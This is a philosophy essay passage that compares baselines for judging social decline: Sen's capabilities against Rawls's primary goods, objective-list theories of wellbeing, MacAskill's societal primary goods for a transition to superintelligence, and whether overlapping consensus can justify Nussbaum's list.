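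Sen then supposes that she is not unhappy, perhaps because she has a sunny temperament, low expectations or a belief that she will be rewarded in the afterlife. Equalising happiness would then do nothing for her either. Most people would still think she has a claim to help with getting about, and that claim cannot rest on her happiness or her share of primary goods. Sen concludes that it rests on a basic capability, the ability to move around. He accuses Rawls of a kind of fetishism for treating goods as a person's advantage, when advantage depends on the relation between goods and people.

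Disability is the clearest case, but Sen points out that needs also vary with health, climate, location, work and even body size. These differences affect comparisons over time as well as between people. If a population ages and more people need expensive help to leave the house, more people will be stuck at home even if average income and rights stay the same.

Rawls replied that his list already takes capabilities into account, because it is based on what people with the two moral powers need to be full members of society. He also argued that the list is more flexible than Sen supposed. It is applied to each person's expectation of primary goods over a whole life, and income can include government services such as medical care. Two people can therefore start with equal expectations, as they would if they held the same insurance policy, even if one later has an accident and receives far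 more treatment. Legislators would set the level of care once they knew how common and how costly various illnesses were. They would give priority to treatment that allows people to resume a normal life in society.

Rawls thought that differences in ability above the minimum needed to take part in society required no adjustment beyond fair opportunities for education and training. He also doubted that anyone could measure the full range of people's capabilities. He set aside the case of people with disabilities so severe that they can never cooperate in the normal way. He thought it obvious that we have duties to them, but did not know whether his theory could be extended to determine how weighty those duties are. A list based on agency has much the same gap.

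The insurance argument works well for a person who breaks a leg, but it is less clear how it applies to Sen's example. Someone who cannot walk may work, vote and raise children all her life, so she is neither temporarily ill nor unable to cooperate. Rawls could say that legislators should pay for her wheelchair because she needs it to have fair opportunities. But to decide how much to pay, they would need to know where she can and cannot go, which is information about her capabilities. Rawls and Sen are closer on this point than their exchange suggests. Sen called basic capabilities a natural extension of Rawls's concern with primary goods, and Rawls agreed that comparisons between people must take basic capabilities into account. They disagree mainly about whether to measure capabilities directly or to rely on goods, which are easier to observe, and correct for the worst errors.

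### Why a resource baseline has to move

The problem becomes harder to correct when the two societies are decades apart. Seebohm Rowntree found that 31 per cent of the working-class population of York, England, was poor in 1936. When he applied the same standard in 1951, the figure was below 3 per cent. By then the Labour government was telling voters that it had banished destitution. The sociologist Peter Townsend answered that the necessities of life change as society does. Using a higher poverty line, he found that as many as one in seven Britons were poor in 1960.

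Sen (1983), in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, agreed that the old poverty line had become too low, but he thought many researchers had drawn the wrong lesson from this. Some had begun to treat poverty as simply having less than others. If the poor are defined as the bottom tenth of the population, no policy can abolish poverty, and a general collapse need not increase it. In the Dutch famine of 1944–45, hunger was so widespread that comparing the poor with everybody else could have missed much of the disaster.

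Another common method set the poverty line at the level of state benefits. When a government raised benefits to help the poor, it also raised the line, so more people counted as poor. This is a simple example of drift, because the government could reduce measured poverty by cutting benefits.

Sen argued that poverty is absolute in terms of capabilities but often relative in terms of goods. He took his main example from Adam Smith, who observed that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, whereas an eighteenth-century European labourer would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Both the Roman and the labourer needed to be able to appear in public without shame, but the labourer needed more goods to do it because he lived among people who owned more.

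The argument does not depend on shame. Sen cites an unpublished note by Theo Cooper, who pointed out that a child in Western Europe or North America might be unable to follow the school programme without a television at home, while a child in Tanzania could manage without one. Similarly, where most families own cars, public transport may be poor, so a family without a car can find it harder to get about than it would in a poorer country.

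Suppose a family has the same income after inflation in 1960 and 2000, but by 2000 its neighbours have bought cars and the bus company has closed the route. The family is worse off if the baseline is the ability to get to work and to the shops, but not if it is a fixed income. Rawls's list doesn't name a sum of money, so someone using it could raise the income that counts as enough. But they would need a reason to raise it by a particular amount, and the obvious reason is that getting to work now costs that much.

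Even so, not every capability is a fixed standard. Sen says that absolute needs can change over time. What people find shameful also depends on their culture, so a society could give its poorest members Smith's capability of appearing in public without shame by teaching them not to be ashamed of rags, without improving their clothes. Capabilities such as getting about or following a lesson are safer for comparing distant dates, since an observer can check them without relying on feelings people have learned.

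### Do primary goods favour individualists?

Early critics of Rawls doubted that primary goods are equally useful for every way of life. Adina Schwartz objected to the assumption that everyone would prefer more of them to less. Someone who turned out to be a socialist could find a society arranged around a preference for more wealth unacceptable. Thomas Nagel argued that the list favours individualistic aims over those that depend on particular relations between people. Money and personal liberty are very useful to someone who wants to build a business or travel, but less useful to someone who wants to live in a close religious community, because that also requires other people who want the same thing.

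Part of the reply is that primary goods need not be private possessions. Rawls notes that members of a religious sect share control of church property, and that university teachers have some control over the university's wealth. Freedom of association is a basic liberty, so people can pool what they have. They can also give it away, as monks do. More fundamentally, Rawls claims that primary goods are fair to citizens, not that they strike a fair balance between ways of life. Citizens may use them for any way of life that justice permits.

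This is a good answer to a person who says that a list of primary goods treats her unjustly, but it does less to show that the list can detect decline. In a fishing village, for example, young people might become richer and freer to leave, and most might go. Those who stay might also have higher incomes and all their rights, but lose the choir, the lifeboat crew and eventually the school. Every individual's share of primary goods may have risen. Villagers who said that something had been lost would not be confused, but they could barely describe the loss using Rawls's list.

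### Primary goods for a whole society

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, applies the idea of primary goods to whole societies. MacAskill asks what people should aim for during a transition to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. He distrusts detailed utopias because earlier ones often look appalling to later generations. He also thinks that solving the most urgent problem first, and then the next, gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. His alternative is "viatopia", an intermediate state in which society is on track for a near-best future. People can aim for this state without knowing what that future would be, just as lost travellers can see the point of climbing to higher ground before they know where they should end up.

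To describe such a state, MacAskill introduces "societal primary goods", which are things that would benefit a society whatever future its members are aiming for. He suggests five:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to coordinate so as to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

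He calls the list provisional. He also wants societies to do other things that help them steer towards good futures, such as keeping many options open, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and arranging public debate so that better arguments tend to win.

MacAskill uses Rawls's 1971 definition of primary goods, as what rational people want whatever else they want, rather than his later one, as what free and equal citizens need. MacAskill's examples include the natural goods of health and intelligence as well as social ones. His larger change is to treat the goods as belonging to a society. Rawls uses his list to compare people's shares, whereas a society could have all five of MacAskill's goods while a small group owned nearly everything. On the other hand, claims of decline are about whole societies, and some things that matter to them, such as a low risk of nuclear war, cannot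 be divided into shares.

Applying primary goods to societies instead of individuals also weakens one reply to the charge of individualism, which is that a person who has no use for wealth can give it away. Someone who thinks that advanced technology corrupts human life cannot opt out of her society's technology in the same way, because she has to live among its effects. Technology and abundance are therefore harder to present as neutral goods for a society than income is for an individual. Peace and a low risk of catastrophe are easier to present as neutral, since people with almost any aim need a society that survives.

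The imagined society of 2060 might do very well on the five goods, since it is rich and technically advanced and could easily be peaceful and safe. It would have declined on the additional conditions if its members could no longer change direction or had stopped reflecting on whether they should. A judgment about 2060 depends mostly on those conditions, which are more open to dispute than the five goods.

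### Can a good stop being all-purpose?

The particular goods people need change over time, but it is less obvious whether people could stop needing something as general as paid work. Suppose AI systems and robots can do every job more cheaply than a human, so nobody needs human labour.

Wages are the easier case because Rawls's list of primary goods includes income, not wages specifically. People could instead receive an income from company shares or from the state. If those payments were as large and as secure as wages had been, people would have no less of the fourth primary good, income and wealth. Security matters because Rawls counts what people can expect over a complete life, so a payment that a government could stop next year is worth less than the same sum from a dependable source.

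Free choice of occupation is harder to assess. Nobody in the automated society forbids anyone to be a nurse, but hospitals do not hire human nurses. Rawls's second item requires a background of diverse opportunities as well as the legal freedom to choose, so it seems to have shrunk. But he listed it because it lets people pursue different ends and change their minds. A would-be historian who can work in the archives without earning a living, and can give it up for gardening at forty, may be better able to pursue and change her ends than most people were in 2026.

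The would-be nurse, by contrast, wants to look after people who need her, and no income can replace that need. For her, the occupation was part of the end, not just a means to it. Work may also support the fifth primary good, the social bases of self-respect. On one interpretation of Rawls, self-respect includes the belief that one's contribution to social cooperation matters. If so, a society without useful work would have to offer people other ways to contribute, perhaps in politics or in caring for one another, or it would lose some of those social bases.

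Rawls did not consider an economy of this kind. He assumed that all citizens are willing to work, and worried that people who chose to surf all day off Malibu might count as the least advantaged because they had no earnings. One of his solutions was to add leisure to the list of primary goods. Someone who does no work has eight more hours of leisure than someone with a standard working day, and those hours would count as equal to the primary goods that the worst-off workers have. But he added that society must then ensure that opportunities for fruitful work are generally available. Without that condition, a nurse who lost her job to a machine would count as having gained eight hours of leisure a day.

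Rawls's idea of citizenship contains a related assumption. He saw citizens as people who cooperate over a complete life, and he took it for granted that without their cooperation there would be nothing to distribute. A fully automated economy would produce plenty to distribute without it. People could still cooperate by obeying fair laws and governing themselves together, so the two moral powers would still have a purpose, and the political liberties that serve them would stay on the list of primary goods. Choice of occupation would stay on the list only if people still needed something like a job to find out whether a way of life suits them.

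## Can objective-list theories of wellbeing supply the baseline?

Rawls's list of primary goods barely covers the losses of the would-be nurse whom no hospital will hire or the villagers whose choir and school have closed. Philosophers of wellbeing ask what makes a life go well for the person living it, rather than what a society owes its members. Some answer with a list of things that are good in themselves, such as friendship or achievement.

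Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, sorted theories of wellbeing into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils their desires. On objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit suggests these might include knowledge, moral goodness, being a good parent and awareness of true beauty. The list can also include bad things, such as being deceived, manipulated or deprived of liberty.

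The three kinds of theory agree about most ordinary lives because most people want the things on these lists and enjoy having them, as Heathwood (2020) points out in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*. Philosophers therefore test the theories on strange cases. Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass in different lawns. In Parfit's version, the man knows he could produce important results in applied mathematics but still prefers counting grass. If his informed desires settle what is good for him, counting grass may be the best life he could have, which many people find hard to believe.

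Another of Parfit's cases is closer to the worry about social change. Someone injects you with a drug that feels neither pleasant nor painful, but you then wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, which you always have to hand. If wellbeing is the sum of fulfilled desires, the drug has improved your life. A society could similarly give its members strong new desires that it can easily satisfy. Parfit thinks desire theorists can avoid this result by counting only preferences about your life, or a large part of it, as a whole, since you would prefer not to be an addict. Heathwood doubts that the result is a problem. On Parfit's own account of pleasure, an experience that you want while you are having it is pleasant, so the daily dose would be pleasant, like a morning coffee that is always available.

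### What is good for people, and why

Theorists of wellbeing can also agree that something is bad for people but explain why in opposite ways. Desire theorists think deception is bad for people because they do not want to be deceived, whereas objective-list theorists think people do not want to be deceived because it is bad for them.

Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, uses Roger Crisp's distinction between enumerative theories, which list the things that are good for us, and explanatory theories, which explain what makes them good. Similarly, the Ten Commandments list wrong actions, while divine-command theory explains that actions are wrong because God forbids them.

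On this division, hedonism is an objective list with one item. It implies that pleasure is good even for an ascetic who avoids it for fear of angering his god, so hedonists cannot object that longer lists ignore what people want. A desire theory is explanatory. It gives the condition that good things must meet, but we have to find out what people desire to know which things meet it. Woodard (2012), in *Classifying theories of welfare*, replies that "whatever Smith desires" could also count as a list, though not a very informative one.

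An observer judging decline needs to know which things are good for people more than why they are good. Two people can agree that friendship belongs on the list even if one thinks God made humans for company and the other thinks friendship needs no further explanation. "Whatever Smith desires" would be a poor baseline, even if Woodard is right to call it a list, because its contents change whenever Smith's desires change.

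### Finnis's list and Fletcher's

The legal philosopher John Finnis names seven basic goods, which *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights* (2020) describes as the starting points of all practical deliberation. Fletcher proposes six goods that have little in common with Finnis's: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue.

| Finnis | Fletcher |
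|---|---|
| Life, including health | No counterpart |
| Knowledge | Not a separate item; counts through achievement or virtue |
| Play | No counterpart, though play usually brings pleasure |
| Aesthetic experience | No counterpart; he leaves it for later testing |
| Sociability, or friendship | Friendship |
| Practical reasonableness: directing one's life and character by reason | Some overlap with virtue and self-respect |
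| Religion: harmony with whatever lies behind the order of the world | No counterpart |
| Not basic: virtues are ways of pursuing the basic goods | Virtue |
| Not basic: pleasure is one aspect of taking part in a good | Pleasure and happiness |
| No separate item | Achievement |
| No separate item | Self-respect |

Only friendship appears on both Finnis's list and Fletcher's. Some of the other differences are only in how the lists classify the same gain. A wowho learns ancient Greek gains knowledge on Finnis's list and achievement on Fletcher's, so both count her as better off. The disagreement about pleasure is more substantial. Finnis appeals to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank for the rest of your life. He thinks nobody sensible would plug in, because people want to do things, not merely feel as if they were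 doing them. Fletcher could agree and still count pleasure as one good among six.

Whether a change counts as a decline can also depend on the list. When people stop going to church, they lose some of a basic good on Finnis's list, unless they find another way of dealing with the questions that religion addresses. On Fletcher's list they lose nothing directly, although they may lose friends they saw at church.

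Defenders of these theories think the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, argues that theorists can identify a fairly determinate list, and offers loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure as examples. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, goes further, claiming that friendship, knowledge and achievement feature on every list. This is too strong, since Fletcher does not list knowledge as a separate good and Finnis does not list achievement as one. But few philosophers would deny that a life with all three is usually better than a life with none.

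### Is the choice of items arbitrary?

Critics object that an objective list is just a collection of things its author happens to value. Hedonists recognize only one good, and desire theorists explain all goods in the same way, but the six or seven goods on an objective list may have nothing in common that makes them good.

Fletcher replies that every theory of wellbeing reaches a point where it can explain no further. A hedonist asked why pleasure is good for people, or a desire theorist asked why getting what they want is good for them, may be unable to do much more than restate the theory. A desire theory goes one step deeper than a list, but he thinks that as a result it counts too many things as good for us. In Parfit's example, you meet a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and you strongly want him to recover. You never see him again, and he recovers without your ever hearing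 of it. On the simplest desire theory, his recovery makes your life go better.

Finnis also does not explain why his basic goods are good. He holds that they are self-evident and that nobody can derive them from facts about what people do. He cites surveys by anthropologists and philosophers which found that every human society values play and knows friendship, but he does not treat these findings as proof.

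Fletcher's reply, that explanation has to stop somewhere, puts objective lists on a par with their rivals. A hedonist cannot dismiss the observer's list merely because it has no deeper justification, since hedonism has none either. But this gives the hedonist no reason to accept the list. Someone could use the same reply to defend a list that included military glory and family honour, and a resident of 2060 could use it just as fairly to defend a list that left out friendship.

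Fletcher proposes a test for choosing between lists, which compares two people who have exactly the same amounts of everything on a list. If giving one of them something else seems to make her better off, that is evidence for adding it. If giving one of them more of a listed item, such as friendship, seems to leave the two equally well off, that item may not belong on the list.

An example supports Fletcher's suggestion that listing knowledge separately would count the same benefit twice. Suppose that Anna and Beth have the same amounts of all six of Fletcher's goods, but Anna also knows how her city's water supply works. If she spent years finding out, she may well seem better off. But then she has also achieved something and probably exercised some intellectual virtues, so she and Beth were not equal in the other goods after all. If Anna instead heard it all on the radio while washing up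 and never uses it, the two can be equal in those goods, but most of her advantage disappears.

In another example, by contrast, Anna knows what her late father was really like, while Beth has believed a flattering story about hers all her life. Neither woman ever tried to find out, and nothing else differs. Some people will think that Anna is better off, and others will see no difference. Fletcher treats such reactions only as evidence, which further argument can overturn. But the reactions still depend on who is imagining the case, and people who care little about truth, or about friends, may end up with a different list.

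Reichlin tries to reduce this reliance on intuition by naming a feature that all the goods share, which he calls desirability. It has five conditions:

1. Most people want the thing most of the time.
2. Most people who get it welcome it, even if they did not want it before.
3. The satisfaction lasts.
4. People can come to appreciate a benefit that they had not noticed.
5. People miss it deeply when they lose it.

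Revenge fails the third condition because its satisfaction soon fades. Health passes all five, although hardly anyone takes pleasure in being healthy until they fall ill. Reichlin's resulting list contains friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy or freedom, and health, and it is open to additions.

The fifth condition treats the experience of loss as evidence, which seems useful for judging decline, but only people who once had a good can miss it. If a good fades over several generations, there may never be a time when many people feel its absence, much as Pauly's proud anglers did not miss the fish their grandparents had caught.

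The first condition is more awkward, because Reichlin makes all five conditions necessary while maintaining that desires only reveal what is good and do not make it good. If most people stopped wanting friends, friendship would fail the first condition and drop off the list. He might avoid this by counting what people have wanted throughout history. That would fit his view that desirability rests on basic features of human nature, but he does not spell it out.

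### The alienation objection

A well-chosen list could still face an objection from the philosopher Peter Railton. He thinks nothing can be good for a person if it has no appeal at all to them, and that a theory which allowed this would give an "intolerably alienated" picture of someone's good. Fletcher agrees that some lists deserve this criticism. If a list included only belonging to a certain kind of community and doing a certain kind of work, people could score highly on it while loathing their lives.

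He answers that every item on his own list already involves the person's attitudes. Nobody can achieve an aim without having one, and friendship consists partly of affection. A woman's feelings do not determine whether friendship is good for her, but she cannot score highly on friendship if she feels nothing for anyone.

Reichlin finds this incomplete, because someone can slip into a friendship and come to care about the friend without ever having wanted friendship. A monk, for example, might grow fond of another monk while believing that he ought to love everyone equally. Fletcher's list counts the friendship as good for him, though he regards it as a temptation. Reichlin would predict that most reasonable people come to value such goods once they have experienced them, and he accepts that a few never will. Rice argues more bluntly that things can benefit people who have no positive attitude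 towards them at all.

Anyone using Finnis's list would need one of these other replies, since a person can be healthy without caring about health.

### A society that stopped caring about friends

Suppose that in 2026, 80 of every 100 people want close friends and 60 of those 80 have them. By 2060 only 10 want close friends, and all 10 have them. On Fletcher's list this is a large loss, because the number of people with close friends has fallen from 60 to 10. It is still a loss if people no longer care about friends. Friendship consists partly of caring, so their indifference is part of the loss.

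A desire theory may miss this, because the number of people who want close friends and lack them has fallen from 20 to none. If people have also come to want things they can easily get, perhaps solitary games, the total number of fulfilled desires may have risen.

The verdict depends on whose desires count. Heathwood describes an eccentric billionaire who offers to move you to another city, with a new career and new friends, none of which appeals to you. If you accepted, you would never see your old friends again, but a pill would gradually make you want the new life and stop missing the old one. More of your desires would then be fulfilled than if you had stayed. You would therefore be better off, judged by the desires you would come to have. Heathwood accepts this conclusion, though he would refuse the offer himself.

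A desire theorist could judge the new life by your actual desires instead, but then the answer depends on what you choose. If you refuse the pill, the new life would have been worse, but if you accept it, the desires it gives you become your actual ones and the life you left behind was worse. The observer from 2026 and the resident of 2060 face a similar problem, since each society may be better by its own members' desires. An objective list avoids this problem by applying one standard to both dates.

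Fletcher's list helps much less with the loss of political influence. None of his six items is political, and he leaves freedom and autonomy for later testing. Reichlin lists both, but supports them by pointing to how depressed people become when a democracy fails, and the residents of 2060 were content.

### Perfectionist and hybrid alternatives

Fletcher acknowledges in *A Painful End for Perfectionism?* that perfectionists can accept exactly the same list. Perfectionists add that the items are good because they develop or exercise human capacities. Gwen Bradford defends this view, arguing that it keeps what is attractive about objective lists and gives them a unifying justification. If she is right, the observer has a reason beyond intuition for including friendship.

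Fletcher objects that perfectionism cannot explain why pain is bad. A toothache exercises the capacity to feel just as much as a massage does. The toothache doesn't have to involve a malfunction either, since nerves that signal damage to a tooth are working properly. Bradford's more refined explanation is that nearly everyone has the general aim of feeling good, and pain is bad because it defeats that aim. But a newborn baby plausibly feels pain without having any such aim.

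People can agree that pain is bad while disagreeing about why, so this objection does limited damage to perfectionism as a source of baselines. A more serious difficulty is that perfectionists must decide which human capacities matter. Nussbaum had to do the same in her argument from a truly human life, which could not exclude some capacities, including cruelty. Reichlin also thinks objective lists are easier to defend without the controversial theories of human nature that many perfectionists rely on.

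Hybrid theories combine a list with people's own attitudes. Parfit describes one at the end of his discussion. He suggests that having knowledge while strongly wanting it may be very good, even if knowledge without any enjoyment and enjoyment of worthless things are each worth nothing. Hedonists argue that knowledge or love would be worth nothing to someone who neither enjoyed it nor wanted it, and conclude that only the enjoyment has value. Parfit replies that this assumes that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts.

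Some changes would count as losses on a theory like this but not on a plain list. Suppose that people in 2060 know as much as people did in 2026 but have stopped caring about knowledge. Finnis would regret their indifference but would still count the knowledge as a good. On Parfit's combined view, the knowledge would have lost most of its value to them.

Van Weelden (2017), in *The Disjunctive Hybrid Theory of Prudential Value*, objects that requiring both parts is too strict. On his theory, a thing is good for someone if that person cares about it enough and in the right way, or if it has the right kind of value independently of anyone's attitudes. The decline in friendship would still be a loss, but solitary games could now be a gain simply because people cared about them, and the observer would have to weigh one against the other. Heathwood notes that plain lists also need weights, and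 neither Fletcher nor Finnis provides them. Fletcher leaves the question open, while Finnis denies that the basic goods have any objective ranking. He observes that life seems more important than knowledge or play to someone who is drowning, but that each of the other goods can seem most important when attention turns to it.

### How wellbeing lists differ from capability lists

Nussbaum's list would lead to a different judgment of the society that stopped caring about friends. If its members have every opportunity to form friendships and choose not to, they have kept the capability. Fletcher's list concerns the friendships people actually have, so it covers a change that a list of opportunities leaves out. But unlike Nussbaum's, it also implies that a contented hermit lacks something good.

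Wellbeing lists usually have no threshold either. Fletcher takes no position on whether a good life needs a minimum of each item. If people go from ten close friends to five, they have less of a good thing, even though five may be plenty. An observer can record this fall without deciding how many friends are enough, but needs a further standard to argue that the number has fallen too far.

A theory of wellbeing also places no obligations on the state, unlike Nussbaum's entitlements. Fletcher stresses that his list leaves open what anyone should do about people who do not want the things on it, and that others may not force something on you just because it is good for you. This removes one complaint of the Humorless Warrior, who objected to paying taxes for other people's play. Finnis's list includes play, but does not by itself require the Warrior to pay for anything. It does imply that his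 life would be better with some play, and he may still see no reason to agree.

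## Does an overlapping consensus justify a list?

The Humorless Warrior has yet to hear an argument for valuing play that he must accept, and people with other views of life could resist other items in the same way. For questions of justice, Rawls suggested looking for political principles that people accept for their own reasons, whatever their view of life, without first settling whose view is correct. He called such agreement an overlapping consensus, and Nussbaum has relied on it to defend her ten capabilities.

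### How a consensus differs from a truce

Rawls came to think that *A Theory of Justice* had a serious problem with political stability. Given reasonable pluralism, a free society's stability cannot depend on everyone adopting the same comprehensive doctrine. As Brooks (2021) explains in *Are Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?*, Rawls also refused to give any doctrine official priority, because this would deny the equality of citizens who hold other doctrines.

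Rawls's solution starts with what he calls a political conception of justice, which covers only a society's basic institutions. It is also "freestanding", meaning that the case for it uses ideas such as fair cooperation between free and equal citizens, without premises about God or the purpose of life. He then asks whether people can endorse this conception from within each reasonable doctrine.

An overlapping consensus differs from a truce. Suppose Catholics and Protestants share a town and leave each other's churches alone because neither group is strong enough to suppress the other. Rawls calls this a modus vivendi, which Stark (2009), in *Respecting Human Dignity*, describes as a mere balance of power. If the Catholics grow to nine-tenths of the town, they lose their reason to keep the agreement.

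Now suppose the Catholics come to believe that God wants only freely given faith, and the Protestants that no government has authority over conscience. Their atheist neighbours think people should live by their own judgment. Each group now has a reason to tolerate the others even when it could get away with persecuting them. They still have no theology in common, but toleration would survive a change in their relative numbers. Rawls calls this "stability for the right reasons".

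The townspeople share only a rule, however, and Rawls wants agreement to go deeper. Stark points out that Rawls's consensus includes the ideas behind the principles, such as society as a fair system of cooperation and citizens as free and equal. The three groups could all support toleration but disagree about whether women or servants are the equals of their masters.

### Nussbaum's version

Nussbaum also presents her list as a freestanding political conception, which people can accept without agreeing on why it is right. She expects them to reach it by imagining a life without each capability and concluding that such a life would not be worthy of human dignity. In The Nation's *Martha Nussbaum Thinks the So-Called Retreat of Liberalism Is an Academic Fad*, she says political principles should rest on "a partial doctrine" that people with the major religious and secular views can come to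 accept over time.

Nussbaum designed several features of the list to make an overlapping consensus easier to reach, as Sławiński (2017) recounts in *Liberalizm Marthy C. Nussbaum*. The items are abstract and open to revision, and nobody has to use the opportunities they protect. A country's failure to meet the list does not justify another country in invading it.

Nussbaum's consensus is more ambitious than Rawls's in that she hopes it will cross national borders, but it may be less ambitious as a form of justification. According to Stark, Nussbaum justifies the list mainly through reflective equilibrium, adjusting general principles and particular moral judgments until they fit together. Discussions with women's groups and others add support by showing what people want when they are well informed and treat one another as equals. The consensus is then used to show that a society could keep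 to the list over time.

### Stability and correctness

Claassen and Düwell object that an overlapping consensus cannot justify a list. Rawls introduced the idea to show that his conception of justice could last, and people can agree for a long time on something false. In the centuries when most political thinkers took inequality for granted, followers of several rival doctrines could have sincerely agreed, each for their own reasons, that women needed no say in politics.

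On Stark's reading, Nussbaum can reply that reflective equilibrium justifies the list and the consensus only makes it stable. This meets the objection, but it rests the list on the considered judgments of whoever does the reflecting. It will not reassure a critic who thinks that claims of decline express the speaker's own values.

Nussbaum sometimes also expects the consensus to show that her principles are justifiable to everyone who must live under them. She wants them to be justifiable in this way even though she rejects the social contract, in which principles are just if suitably placed people would choose them. Stark argues that the consensus cannot show that they are justifiable if Rawls is right about how deep it must go. For Rawls, people must be able to accept the reasoning behind the principles as well as the principles themselves. The justification must exist before they can accept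 it, so their acceptance cannot provide it.

Agreement still has some moral importance because governments enforce principles of justice. Stark holds that people who can act for reasons have a dignity that the state violates if it coerces them without giving them a reason they can accept. On this view, it could be wrong to force even a correct principle on someone.

An observer who says that 2060 is worse than 2026 is not forcing anyone to do anything, so agreement is useful mainly for answering the charge that the baseline is just the speaker's taste. That charge is hard to sustain if a Catholic, a Buddhist and a utilitarian all have grounds for accepting an item. Agreement can therefore help a list pass the test of acceptability to rival value views, but it does not show that the list is correct, since all three could be mistaken.

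### Who counts as reasonable?

Rawls and Nussbaum look for agreement only among reasonable people, which raises the suspicion that the definition of "reasonable" determines the result. If anyone who rejects the list counts as unreasonable, a consensus on it is guaranteed.

*Public Reason and the Central Human Capabilities* (2025) starts from a related dilemma that Iris van Domselaar put to Nussbaum in 2009. If "reasonable" means very little, the consensus only reflects what people happen to accept, and Nussbaum has no way to say that they have applied her list wrongly. If the word means enough to rule out such mistakes, it will favour some doctrines over others, so the consensus will not be neutral.

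Van Domselaar's example is the Dutch debate about prostitution, in which a popular argument was that the state should no more stop people from becoming sex workers than from becoming plumbers. She cites research indicating that most sex workers have a traumatic past, often including sexual abuse, which suggests that many lack the capability for free choice on which the argument depends. If public agreement determines what the list requires, that argument could prevail even though some people remain below the threshold.

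In 2011 Nussbaum gave "reasonable" a purely ethical meaning. She proposed that citizens are reasonable if they respect other citizens, even if their own doctrines are strange or badly argued. Rawls had also required doctrines to be coherent and to belong to a tradition that develops in response to arguments. Sławiński reports that Nussbaum worried these conditions would exclude Christianity and Judaism as well as New Age beliefs, although religious believers were the people Rawls most wanted to persuade.

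Her definition admits more people to the consensus but does not resolve the dilemma. It gives van Domselaar no standard for correcting respectful people who misapply the list, and it still excludes anyone who denies that people are owed equal respect. This exclusion matters because Nussbaum asks people to begin from human dignity and, as Katzer points out, her idea of dignity already contains equality. On political rights, the consensus only draws out what its members already assumed. It could still be informative about items such as play, because people who believe in equality may well disagree about them.

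People with severe cognitive impairments are also missing from the consensus, since they cannot weigh reasons and accept principles. Others could accept the list on their behalf, but Stark points out that Nussbaum rejected this solution when defenders of the social contract proposed it. Nussbaum objected that it would make the interests of impaired people count only because someone else cared about them.

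Under the ethical definition, people can be reasonable even if they see no need for an effective say in government. The residents of 2060 may respect one another fully, and since all of them have equally little influence, nobody there is treated as an inferior. In that case, the observer from 2026 cannot leave them out of the consensus merely because they disagree.

### Is the list an ideal of autonomy in disguise?

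Linda Barclay argued in 2003 that Nussbaum's list comes from a comprehensive doctrine after all, one that puts individual choice above other values. She contrasted the list with Rawls's primary goods, which are only means to whatever people want, whereas Nussbaum describes the capabilities as valuable in themselves.

Barclay gives friendship as one example. Forcing people to be friends would destroy what is good about friendship, so it makes sense for a state to protect only the opportunity for it. But if friendship is part of a fully human life, someone who turns it down has a poorer life, and Nussbaum does not want to say this. According to Sławiński, Barclay's explanation is that Nussbaum cares most about the choice. Barclay is also unimpressed by the hope that people everywhere will come to support the list, since everyone who invents a political theory hopes for that.

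Nussbaum replied the same year. She said she had taken ideas from Aristotle and Marx without the rest of their philosophies, as Rawls had done with Kant. She also divided the Enlightenment ideal of moral autonomy into three claims: that morality does not need God, that human beings are the final judges of their own conduct, and that people should reflect critically on their lives. Religious believers cannot accept the first two, but many can accept the third, which is the only one on her list, where she calls it practical reason. A woman who thinks carefully about her life and then joins a convent, where she will obey a superior, has used this capability, and the state need not teach that she would have done better to stay independent.

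This is a good answer about practical reason, but other items are harder to defend in the same way. Brooks points out that bodily integrity, as Nussbaum describes it, includes choice about reproduction, which Roman Catholics could not be expected to accept from the outset. The Puritans did not regard leisure as a good.

Begon (2017) argues in *Capabilities for All?* that the difficulty lies in the idea of a capability itself. Each capability on Nussbaum's list is an opportunity to do something she judges valuable, so it offers little to people who do not value doing it or cannot do it. In some cases Nussbaum also goes further than protecting opportunities. She calls health a good whose value does not depend on choice, and she would stop adults from permanently giving up certain capabilities, for example by selling themselves into slavery.

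Begon would redefine capabilities as opportunities to exercise control in central areas of life, whatever people choose to do with it. A society might then owe the Warrior control over his free time instead of an opportunity to laugh, and he could spend that time sharpening his sword. People who disagree about how to live may find this easier to accept. But it makes control what matters in every area, which looks even more like the ideal Barclay thought she had found.

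Nussbaum could accept Barclay's description. Barclay thinks that a comprehensive liberalism would serve Nussbaum's purposes just as well, and *Capabilitarianism* rejects the claim that every political theory built on capabilities should endorse political liberalism. Openly depending on one doctrine may be acceptable for a theory of justice, but it is a bigger problem for a baseline, because it gives followers of other doctrines no particular reason to use the list.

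### Agreement beyond constitutional democracies

Katzer explains that Rawls, writing for citizens of a democratic society, treated its main institutions as a store of shared ideas from which a political conception could start. People who have grown up with elections and independent courts probably share some ideas about equality and fairness. In a dictatorship there may be no such store, and Rawls did not think the international order should press other states to become liberal. Barclay therefore objected that Nussbaum could only hope for agreement, whereas Rawls could start from existing practices.

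Nussbaum answered that the Western tradition contains many ideas that Rawls would reject, and that equality and mutual respect are not uniquely Western. She also cited as a precedent the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters came from different national and religious traditions and agreed on rights without resolving their theoretical differences. She thinks they did so out of conviction and not just from practical necessity. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain had described this kind of practical agreement before Rawls did, and Nussbaum calls him the founder of political liberalism.

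Katzer doubts that human rights documents show so much. By 2010, when he was writing, more than 160 states had ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that protects individual liberties and the right to vote. Many of them went on violating it, and he suspects that many supported it only in words. Nussbaum herself accepts that universal support for liberal institutions is still something to hope for.

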